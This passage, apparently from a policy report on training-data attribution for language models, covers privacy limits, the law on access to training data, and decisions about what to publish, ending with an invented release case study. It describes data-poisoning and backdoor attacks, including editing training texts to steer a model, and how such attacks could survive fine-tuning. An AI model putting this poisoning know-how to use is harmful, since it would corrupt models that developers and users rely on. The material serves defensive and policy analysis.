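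Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) warn in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that scores can reveal what a dataset contains. A competitor could send thousands of queries to find out which sources a developer had found most useful. Cheng and colleagues suggest naming the source of an influential passage without showing its text, which would protect the passage but might still reveal those sources to the competitor.

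### How much accuracy privacy protection costs

The usual formal protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no result depends much on any one record. A calculation $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=4$, one record can make a result up to 55 times as likely. At $\varepsilon=68$, the permitted factor is about $3\times10^{29}$, so the guarantee means nothing in practice.

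Fu and colleagues explain why differential privacy conflicts with attribution. An influence score measures how much a model depends on one record, and differential privacy limits how much any answer may depend on one record. In the small image network they examined, most scores were close to zero, but a few were several orders of magnitude larger. Noise strong enough to hide the most influential record would obscure nearly all the other scores. Capping the large scores reduces the noise required, but it also hides the differences an investigator is looking for. Even with tight caps, the noise was larger than the average score.

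Adding the noise during training works better. Fu and colleagues trained a small network with such noise on CIFAR-10 and then used TracIn, a method that compares gradients at checkpoints saved during the run. Someone who already has a record can get its score without weakening the protection of the other records. But the developer must have trained the model with this noise from the start, and the privacy guarantee does not cover methods such as SOURCE that need the Hessian of the training data.

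With and without the noise, the lists of the 100 highest-scoring examples shared 52% of their examples at $\varepsilon=68$, 46% at $\varepsilon=7$ and 47% at $\varepsilon=4$. Stronger protection (lower $\varepsilon$) made little difference, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs. The noise only slightly reduced the method's ability to find mislabelled images. A developer cleaning a dataset could accept that reduction, but an investigator tracing one bad answer might lose about half of the most relevant examples.

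The guarantee also applies only when each owner gets the score for their own record, so it does not cover publishing every score. Answering many queries about the same people weakens the protection further. Showing owners only their own scores could suit a royalty scheme for songwriters, but not an auditor, who needs the full ranking.

Private training may not protect secrets in the training data if a service returns too much detail. In Al Mamun and colleagues' tests, private training stopped the poisoned model from writing out the secrets directly. But when the added noise was low enough to keep the model useful, the researchers could still recover the secrets by requesting the model's loss on many candidate records. A public service should therefore avoid returning exact losses.

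Simpler limits also have drawbacks. Showing one example instead of ten cut the share of exposed hospital patients from 75% to 33%, but an investigator would see much less of the evidence. Cheng and colleagues suggest leaving private sources out of the results. If the cause of a bad answer is in a private source, the service would then wrongly list a public document first. The service should at least report how much of the influence came from examples it withheld.

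### Why developers refuse access

Cheng and colleagues expected developers to keep training data private to protect their data selection and avoid lawsuits, and because licences may forbid sharing it and some of it is personal, such as users' chat logs. They added that public attribution would make developers more accountable, which is good for society but gives a company little reason to offer it. They expected a few labs to offer it anyway, to distinguish themselves from competitors.

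Most of these objections concern public access. They are much weaker when an auditor runs queries on the developer's own computers and takes away only approved results, because the licensed text and chat logs stay on those computers. The competitive objection still partly applies, since auditors would learn how the developer selects data and might later work for a rival. Confidentiality agreements reduce that risk but can't remove it.

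Developers' fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, because an auditor's report could become a claimant's main evidence. A developer that broke the law has no legitimate reason to keep that evidence secret, but an honest developer might have to defend itself against claims based on unreliable influence scores. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting auditors report confirmed copies in the training data as findings, and influence scores only as leads.

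Cheng and colleagues thought governments were very unlikely to require public access to training data or attribution, since the United States, for instance, would not want to help Chinese competitors. They thought a government was more likely to require access for qualified auditors, who could use attribution to find the relevant passages without examining the whole dataset.

### What the law provides in December 2026

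In US copyright cases, a judge can order a developer to let the other side's lawyers and experts inspect training data under supervision. This is the closest existing arrangement to an audit, but it depends on what the developer hands over. In July 2026, The New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to penalise OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They allege that the company deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content. The News International's *NYT and US newspapers accuse OpenAI of hiding evidence in copyright dispute* (2026) reports that they also accuse it of failing to provide datasets. These allegations are not court findings.

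Publishers in this case are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Nobody could look for that many by hand, so an order to open the data should also cover the developer's search tools. The main legal question, fair use, was still undecided in mid-November. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties had asked the judge to rule on it without a trial.

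The court in this litigation also ordered OpenAI to provide 20 million chat logs with personal details removed, and let the company use its own tool to remove those details. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, points out that this leaves the developer both holding and redacting the evidence.

Kochetkov reviewed 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued up to June 2026, mainly from the EU, the United States and the UK. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California's AB 2013 requires public summaries of datasets. Two bills in the US Congress would go further. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena records that identify their works, and the CLEAR Act would require a notice for each work in a public database. Both were pending when Kochetkov's review ended,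 and either will lapse if it is still pending when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

| Arrangement | Who gets access to what | Status | Enough for attribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised inspection in US cases | The other side's lawyers and experts see training data | In use, case by case | Only if the order also covers the model |
| EU AI Act | The public gets a summary of training content | Applies to models released since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 | No |
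| California's AB 2013 | The public gets summaries of datasets | Law, with no enforcement mechanism of its own | No |
| TRAIN Act | Copyright owners get records about their own works | Bill, pending in June 2026 | No |
| CLEAR Act | The public gets a notice for each work | Bill, pending in June 2026 | No |
| Qualified auditors | An approved third party examines records or runs queries | Proposal | Yes, with the data and the model |

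The laws and bills in the table concern which data a developer used. None of the documents Kochetkov reviewed requires a developer to disclose how much a work influenced a model's outputs. An author may not even be able to tell from a general summary whether their work was included. In a UK government survey, 63% of artists were unsure whether a developer had used their work for training.

An unusually broad admission can be more useful than a formal summary. Stober and Dornis quote a US court filing in which Suno said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. A songwriter whose recording was online can reasonably assume that Suno trained on it, but not that the recording influenced any particular song Suno generated.

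### What a qualified auditor would need

Kochetkov proposes that developers record every work they collect for training, their legal basis for using it and the date. An independent auditor would check these records and report to a regulator, while the public would still see only summaries. These records would help establish which works a developer used, but not what effect they had. Cheng and colleagues would have auditors run attribution queries, but auditors can't tell from queries alone whether the developer left data out of the index. An auditor therefore needs the records and query access, as well as the model's parameters and any saved checkpoints.

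The auditor should work on the developer's computers, with every query logged and results checked for personal data before they leave. Exact scores would be safer under those conditions than in a public service, so the auditor would not have to accept scores made less accurate by noise added for privacy. The regulator should choose the auditor, because a developer could pick one that asks few questions.

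Records that nobody can check also have to carry a penalty. Kochetkov's model for the auditor is a trustee who monitored Google's promises to French publishers. The trustee reported that Google made its payment offers without ever explaining the formula behind them. The French competition authority decided to treat any promise the trustee could not verify as broken. Under a similar rule for training data, a developer would gain nothing by keeping incomplete records or withholding its search tools.

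## Choose what to publish and how to build the tool

Supervised audits work because the developer controls the data and the model. But once a paper explains an attribution method, readers can apply it to their own models, and nobody can control how they use it. Its inventors can publish more later but can't take back what they have already published, so they have to decide what to withhold before the first release.

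### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines whether published AI research helps people who misuse it more than people who guard against misuse. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain a lot if many of them will work on the problem, a good defence exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it.

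Some of these conditions favour publishing attribution research. Koh and Liang published the formula for editing training examples in 2017, so attackers have had the basic idea for years. The main defenders are companies that train large models, which have the money and staff to act on a warning. However, while a language-model judge can find openly bad training data, researchers have tested few defences against planted text that looks harmless. A paper that improves attacks that use such text mostly helps attackers until someone finds a defence.

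The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, gave more procedural advice in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, and research leaders to review those harms early in a project and commend staff who identify them. It also asked conferences to consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. Early review suits attribution tools because early design choices, such as whether the code can score texts outside the training data, affect how useful a tool is to an attacker. But the advice includes no threshold for how much risk is too much.

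*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a middle course between release and secrecy. The developer keeps the system on its own computers and lets people use it under conditions that the developer can change. This works for queries about a private dataset, because users can't get the dataset elsewhere, but it works badly for a method that runs on any model, because anyone with the paper and an open model can run the method themselves.

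More recent proposals and rules deal mainly with flaws in particular systems, or with risky data and models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who report them in good faith, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every developer it might concern. The 2025 checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has questions about the social effects of a paper's work and about safeguards for any data or model with a high risk of misuse. The question about safeguards would cover a gradient store, but it doesn't clearly cover an attribution library, which is neither data nor a model.

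### How far the comparison with software vulnerabilities holds

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers took many of their ideas about openness from computer security, where disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the vendor privately, the vendor writes a patch, and users install it. Publishing the details afterwards does limited harm, and the prospect of publication pushes slow vendors to act.

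A developer can't patch a poisoned model in the same way. The dependable repair is to find the planted examples, remove them and retrain the model. Retraining takes minutes for a small classifier but could cost as much as the original training for a large language model. Fine-tuning on clean data may only weaken a backdoor, and a filter on the model's answers works only if the developer knows what to block. If the developer has published the parameters, other people's copies stay poisoned. The planted pages may also remain in web archives and enter the next training set.

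Often, researchers also have no single vendor to notify, as they would for a browser flaw, because gradient-based attacks exploit the way nearly everyone trains models. A private warning to a few large labs would not reach the thousands of people who fine-tune open models.

The comparison works better for specific findings. If a researcher uses attribution to find 300 planted examples in a public dataset, the maintainer can delete them, and everyone who trains on the dataset later will benefit. The researcher should report the finding privately and wait for the correction before publishing. Delaying a paper on a general method makes sense only if someone will use the time to build and test a defence.

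An attribution method is also more like scanning software than like a flaw. Security staff use scanners to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and intruders use them on other people's. Security staff usually get more from a scanner because they can run it from inside the network. Developers have a similar advantage with attribution because they hold the training data and checkpoints, but outside auditors lack that access.

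### What three research groups released

Researchers have handled this decision differently in three recent releases. One group published an attack, another published a general attribution method that other researchers later turned into a library, and a third released a model's training data along with a search tool.

| Release | Published | Withheld | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion (2026) | Paper and attack code | Nothing stated | Defenders can learn when the attack works; attackers need a proxy model and a lot of computing power |
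| MAGIC (April 2025) | Paper with the algorithm | No code linked in the main text | None in the main text |
| Bergson (June 2026) | Paper, and a library under the permissive MIT licence | Final products of the biosecurity experiment | Developers can use the method to filter hazardous text |
| OLMoTrace (2025) | Training data, public tool, and core code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence | Nothing stated | People can explore where a model may have learned its wording |

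#### Infusion

Rosser and colleagues released working attack code. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that others could misuse the research, but argue that the need for a proxy model and "substantial computational resources" limits immediate misuse.

The need for a proxy model is a weak barrier, because attackers could calculate edits on public models and use them against commercial systems trained on similar data, as Rosser and colleagues warn. The cost of computing is a barrier to attacks on large models, but not to experiments like theirs, which used a language model small enough to train on one graphics card.

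A better reason for releasing the code is that the attack rarely changed a language model's answers, but that reason may not last. Rosser and colleagues suggest that an attacker could extend the calculation to the whole training process and find edits that survive fine-tuning. Someone could then combine the existing code with more accurate influence estimates, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. A reviewer should therefore consider both the attack code's present results and what it could do with improvements likely in the next few years.

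The defences are also less developed than the attack. Rosser and colleagues propose looking for examples with unusual influence, recording where data came from, and training models so that no small group of documents has too much influence, but they did not test any of these. Defenders can use the attack code to test them, which is a good argument for releasing the code to people who build defences, but a weaker one for releasing it to everyone.

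#### MAGIC and Bergson

The metagradient paper by Engstrom and colleagues, which included the poisoning attack, and the MAGIC paper by Ilyas and Engstrom do not link to code or include an impact statement in their main text. Neither paper gives a reason for the lack of code, so it would be wrong to treat the omission as a safety decision.

These researchers had released attribution code before. Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry worked on both *TRAK*, which came with a public library in 2023, and the later metagradient paper. Ilyas also worked on *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used metagradients to alter training images. It came with code in its supplementary material and a promise of a public repository. Quirke and colleagues describe Bergson as the first open-source implementation of MAGIC, not as the first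 release of metagradient code.

The Bergson paper, by Quirke and colleagues, appeared fourteen months after MAGIC, so publishing the MAGIC algorithm without public code delayed others by at most that long. Quirke and colleagues also improved on MAGIC by adding an option that saves more intermediate states, on the order of 100 for a run of 10,000 updates, so that computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

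Much of Bergson added little to what people could already do. On one computer with eight graphics processors, both Bergson and Kronfluence, an existing open library, could run EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion parameters. For a simpler comparison of gradients, Bergson handled 72 billion parameters and Kronfluence 32 billion. MAGIC was the larger addition and is the method closest to the strongest poisoning attack on images, so a careful release review would have concentrated on it.

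In their ethics statement, Quirke and colleagues focus on hazardous biology and don't discuss poisoning, although the library includes an example of how to detect it. They point out that their fine-tuned model is no more capable than the unfiltered models from the same project. Withholding the map of hazardous text was sensible, but the paper gives detailed training settings, so a skilled group with the same text could probably recreate the map.

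#### OLMoTrace

Liu and colleagues took a different kind of risk, because the training data were already public. The tool mainly makes the data faster to search. Without it, someone would have to download and index the data themselves, and the researchers' own system keeps its index on 40 terabytes of fast disks. Liu and colleagues warn that the tool could make it easier to expose copyrighted text, personal information and toxic content.

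Open data also give attackers the representative sample that Infusion requires, but outside auditors gain more, because attackers can write their own examples.

### Which safeguards survive in open code

A tool's designer can build in limits, but users who have the code can remove them, so the same safeguard may work well in a hosted service and fail completely in a library that users download.

| Safeguard | In a hosted service | In open code |
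|---|---|---|
| Error estimates beside each result | Reach every user | Help honest users; others can ignore them |
| Query log | Can expose suspicious use | Users can switch it off |
| Limit on bulk scoring | Works if people can't easily open many accounts | Users can delete it |
| No data-editing function | Users can't add one | A skilled user can add one |
| Private data and gradient store | Stay with the operator | Stay private only if the operator doesn't publish them |
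| Removal of a document | Applies to all later queries | Doesn't reach copies already downloaded |

In open code, good design mainly protects honest users from mistakes. The developer can protect against hostile users only by leaving parts out, and that protection lasts only until someone rebuilds them. A licence that forbids misuse gives the developer a legal claim against known offenders, but it won't stop an anonymous attacker.

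#### Results that users can interpret

OLMoTrace shows users an 80-token snippet of each matching document, which they can expand to 500 tokens. For most pretraining documents, it also gives the original web page's URL. That is a reasonable amount of detail for public data. A service for private data could show the type of source and the number of similar documents, and let only approved auditors read the text.

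Labels matter as much as the amount of text, so an attribution tool should use different labels for matching words, similar content, predicted effects and effects confirmed by retraining. OLMoTrace, for example, uses brighter colours for documents that share more keywords with the conversation. When Liu and colleagues had a language model judge the results, it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant. A relevant document covers the right subject, but a user could easily take a bright highlight as evidence of influence.

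Influence scores also need an error estimate that a non-specialist can understand. Quirke and colleagues report an LDS of 0.257 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC. That margin is the uncertainty in their measurement of the method's average accuracy, so it might wrongly reassure someone checking whether a particular score is right.

A tool could translate the correlation into the share of comparisons that the method gets right. If predicted and actual effects follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with ordinary correlation $r$, then the chance of putting two randomly chosen subsets in the right order is

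$$P(\text{right order})\;=\;\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

In this test, $r$ was 0.295 for EK-FAC, which gives about 60%, and 0.979 for MAGIC, which gives about 93%. A coin toss would give 50%. These figures apply to subsets of the data in one small test, so the tool should show which model and data they come from. If no comparable test exists, it should list the accuracy as unknown. When the user can do several training runs, the tool should also show how much each score changes across them.

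#### Query logs and limits on bulk scoring

A hosted service can hinder poisoning while still supporting most audits if the operator allows many queries about documents already in the training data but only a few about texts that users supply. Auditors mostly want to rank existing documents, whereas attackers want to score newly written texts, revise them and score them again.

If the service scores at most 50 candidate texts a day for each verified user, an attacker who wants to compare 10,000 would need 200 days. An auditor who submits one bad answer and receives a ranked list of training documents would never reach the limit. A researcher with a good reason to score many new texts could apply for an exception.

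Logs help the operator enforce this. A long series of nearly identical texts suggests that a user is refining a text by trial and error. That user could be a defender testing a filter, so the operator should ask before closing the account. The logs also need protection, because an auditor's queries may contain victims' records or reveal the subject of an investigation. An independent party could hold the logs and delete them after a fixed period.

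None of this stops someone who can score the texts on a good proxy model, so limits on a hosted service are most useful when its model differs a lot from any public one.

#### Separate handling of editing functions

Of all the parts of the calculation, the derivative with respect to an example's content most directly helps someone alter data. It also has defensive uses, as the privacy study by Boglioni and colleagues shows, so leaving it out of a general library seems a simple precaution but could also hinder defenders.

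Some audits test whether a model trained with differential privacy protects its training data as well as promised. The auditor prepares test images called canaries, adds a random half of them to the training data, and then tries to guess from the finished model which ones it was trained on. If the model meets its promised protection of $\varepsilon$, and we ignore the small failure allowance, the guesses can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time on average. For $\varepsilon=1$ that is 73%, so an auditor who gets 90 out of 100 right has strong evidence that the real protection is weaker than promised.

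Ordinary canaries often miss such leaks. Boglioni and colleagues used metagradients to edit canary images so that it would be easier to tell whether a model had trained on them. In some tests, the edited canaries gave estimates of privacy loss more than twice those from ordinary ones. They were designed on a small model trained without differential privacy, but they also worked on larger models trained with it.

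That result supports both sides of the release decision. Editing functions can improve an important safety test, and withholding them would mean losing that benefit. But the edits carried over from a small model to a larger one, which would be just as useful to an attacker. The transfer test measured only whether the edited images stayed recognisable to the new model, which is an easier goal than making it misbehave.

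A sensible compromise is to keep editing functions in a separate package and give it first to people who audit privacy or build defences against poisoning. This would make the general library less convenient for attackers, although a skilled programmer could still add the missing derivative. Code for Infusion is already public, so withholding another version of the same edits would achieve very little, though withholding a much more accurate version could achieve more.

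#### Removal requests

A person who finds their medical record in a training set may ask the operator to remove it. The operator can delete the record, any copies and their entries in the gradient store, but the model will still have learned from the record. As with hidden private sources, the tool may then rank the wrong document first.

When the operator removes an item from the tool, it should record that the item once had a high score for a given query, without keeping anything that identifies the person concerned. It should also explain that removing the item from the tool doesn't remove its effect on the model. If a court case concerns the data, the operator may need to keep a sealed copy as evidence. With a word-for-word index such as OLMoTrace's, the simplest immediate step would be to block the document from the results and delete it when the operator next rebuilds the index.

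### Whether the cost of a gradient store restrains anyone

A complete gradient store for a large model sounds too big for most people to keep. Cheng and colleagues' example has 60 billion training sequences with 16,384 values for each. At one byte per value, that comes to

$$60\times10^{9}\;\times\;16{,}384\;\times\;1\ \text{byte}\;\approx\;9.8\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}\;\approx\;0.98\ \text{petabytes}$$

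Storing each value in two bytes would double the total. The one-byte version would fit on about 50 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. At an assumed $25 per terabyte, the disks would cost roughly $25,000, not including servers and backups. Reading everything once would take about 22 hours if each disk delivered 250 megabytes a second. However, many queries could share one pass, and an approximate index could avoid most of the reading.

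A university department or a well-funded criminal group could afford that. The main obstacle is calculating the gradients, which anyone who received a finished store of them could skip.

Many users don't need to store the gradients. Bergson can read through the training data, calculate each gradient, compare it with a query chosen in advance and keep only the score. At four bytes each, the scores for 60 billion sequences take up 240 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. This saves storage but not computing time, because every new set of queries requires another pass through the data.

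Attackers usually need even less storage. Someone choosing among 10,000 candidate texts would need about 164 megabytes to store all the gradients at the same level of compression, and a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples would need 1.6 gigabytes. The size of a full gradient store therefore mainly limits outside auditors who want to trace a model's pretraining, and hardly affects people who want to poison a small fine-tuning job.

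Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold the store. Anyone who has a document, the model and the compression settings can calculate the document's compressed gradient and look for a match in the store. A close match would show that the document, or a near copy, was in the training data. Hiding the compression settings would hinder this test, but honest users need them to run queries. A developer can avoid this conflict by keeping the store on its own computers and answering queries there.

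### A release decision from start to finish

Suppose a university team has developed an attribution method called Retrace. It uses a few saved checkpoints to follow a language model's training, and it can score any text, including text that wasn't in the training data. Its LDS is 0.75 on fine-tuning runs of a seven-billion-parameter model. The method, the test results and the estimates below are invented.

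The team could release four things: a paper, the scoring code, a script that edits texts to increase their predicted effect, and a gradient store. The store covers two million private customer-service conversations that a company lent for the research. Each conversation's entry takes up 16,384 bytes, so the whole store is only 33 gigabytes, and the cost of storage wouldn't stop anyone from keeping a copy.

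Before deciding, the team compares Retrace with the best existing tools. Investigators' tools include a language-model judge and a probe, and attackers' tools include random search, learned scorers and published editing code. Every attacker can plant 20 examples and run 50 trials.

| Test | Best existing tools | With Retrace scores | With scores and editing script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find harmless-looking planted data | 35% | 70% | 70% |
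| Attack succeeds right after fine-tuning | 48% | 55% | 75% |
| Attack still succeeds after more training on clean data | 10% | 12% | 14% |

The team estimates that 40 investigations and 10 serious attacks a year would use the scoring code. The investigations would find 40 × 0.35 = 14 more causes, and 10 × 0.07 = 0.7 more attacks would succeed. Release would do more good than harm if a successful attack does less than 20 times the harm that finding one cause prevents. The team estimates that it does 5 times as much, because the attacks in its tests affect one company's fine-tuned model and their effects mostly disappear after further training.

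The editing script looks much worse because it would add 10 × 0.20 = 2 successful attacks a year. The team expects it to help privacy auditors find one extra flaw a year, so releasing it to everyone would make sense only if a successful attack did less than half the harm that finding a flaw prevents.

#### The options

The team considers five options:

- **Release everything.** This gives investigators the most freedom, but it also gives attackers the editing script and exposes the company's customers.
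- **Release the paper and scoring code.** Investigators can use Retrace on their own models, and attackers gain seven percentage points.
- **Release only the paper.** If a quarter of both groups could rebuild the method within a year, the benefit and harm would both fall by three-quarters. This would favour defenders only if they were better at rebuilding it than attackers.
- **Offer a query service.** The team expects only four of the 40 investigations to use it, because most developers won't send their models and data to a university. They would find 1.4 more causes, and attackers would gain almost nothing.
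- **Publish nothing.** Nobody gains or loses until another group discovers the same method.

Compared with releasing the paper and code, offering the query service results in 12.6 fewer causes found and 0.7 fewer successful attacks a year. The service would be the better choice only if a successful attack did more than 18 times as much harm as finding a cause prevents. The team estimates this ratio at 5, so the true ratio would have to be almost four times its estimate.

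#### The case for releasing everything

Supporters of full openness have a serious objection to withholding the editing script. They argue that other researchers need to run the attack to check the team's claim that it fades after clean training, and that defenders need realistic attacks to test their filters. They also expect the people with the best connections to get access first while small groups wait. In their view, withholding the script would delay a capable attacker only briefly, because the attacker can read the paper and write a new script starting from published editing code.

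The argument for publishing is strongest for the paper and the scoring code, which would help investigators much more than attackers. It is weaker for the script, because the team can instead give it to several independent groups and ask them to publish their results. That would let others check the claims without making the attack convenient for everyone.

#### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can argue that the team has counted benefits that outsiders won't receive. An investigator needs the training data and checkpoints as well as the code, and most developers share neither the data nor the checkpoints. If only 10 of the 40 investigators had what they needed, they would find 3.5 more causes a year. With 0.7 extra attacks, release would only break even at the team's harm estimate of 5 per attack.

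They can add that releasing too much is a worse mistake than releasing too little. A team can start with a query service and release the code later, but it can't withdraw the code once it's public. People who use a poisoned model had no part in the decision to release the code, and the model's developer may have to retrain it to repair it. Small experiments also provide little evidence about the attacks that a determined group might develop over several years.

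This argument would be decisive if the figure of 40 investigations were a guess, so the team asks for written expressions of interest. It finds 40 planned investigations by developers and companies that already hold the data and checkpoints they need. The team also repeats the attack test on a second model family and gets similar results.

#### The choice and what would reverse it

The team publishes the paper and releases the scoring code under a permissive licence. The code displays its measured accuracy by default and labels every result as a prediction until the user confirms it by retraining. The team gives the editing script only to groups that audit privacy or test defences, and returns the gradient store to the company. The paper includes the attack results, so readers can judge the reasons for restricting the script.

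During testing, the team also found 300 suspicious examples in a public fine-tuning dataset. It reports them to the maintainer and waits 30 days before describing them publicly. The rest of the release doesn't depend on the dataset being corrected, so the team goes ahead with it as planned.

The decision to release the scoring code would be reversed if attacks guided by Retrace scores still succeeded 40% of the time after further training on clean data, compared with 10% for attacks guided by the best existing tools. At ten attacks a year, that difference would mean three more lasting successes. Offering the query service instead would prevent those three successes, but 12.6 fewer causes would be found. The query service would therefore be the better choice if a successful attack did more than 4.2 times as much harm as finding a cause prevents. The team already estimates this ratio at 5,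 and it would have to be higher for a backdoor that survives further training, because a poisoned base model could affect every company that builds on it. The team should therefore finish testing whether attacks survive further training before it uploads any code.
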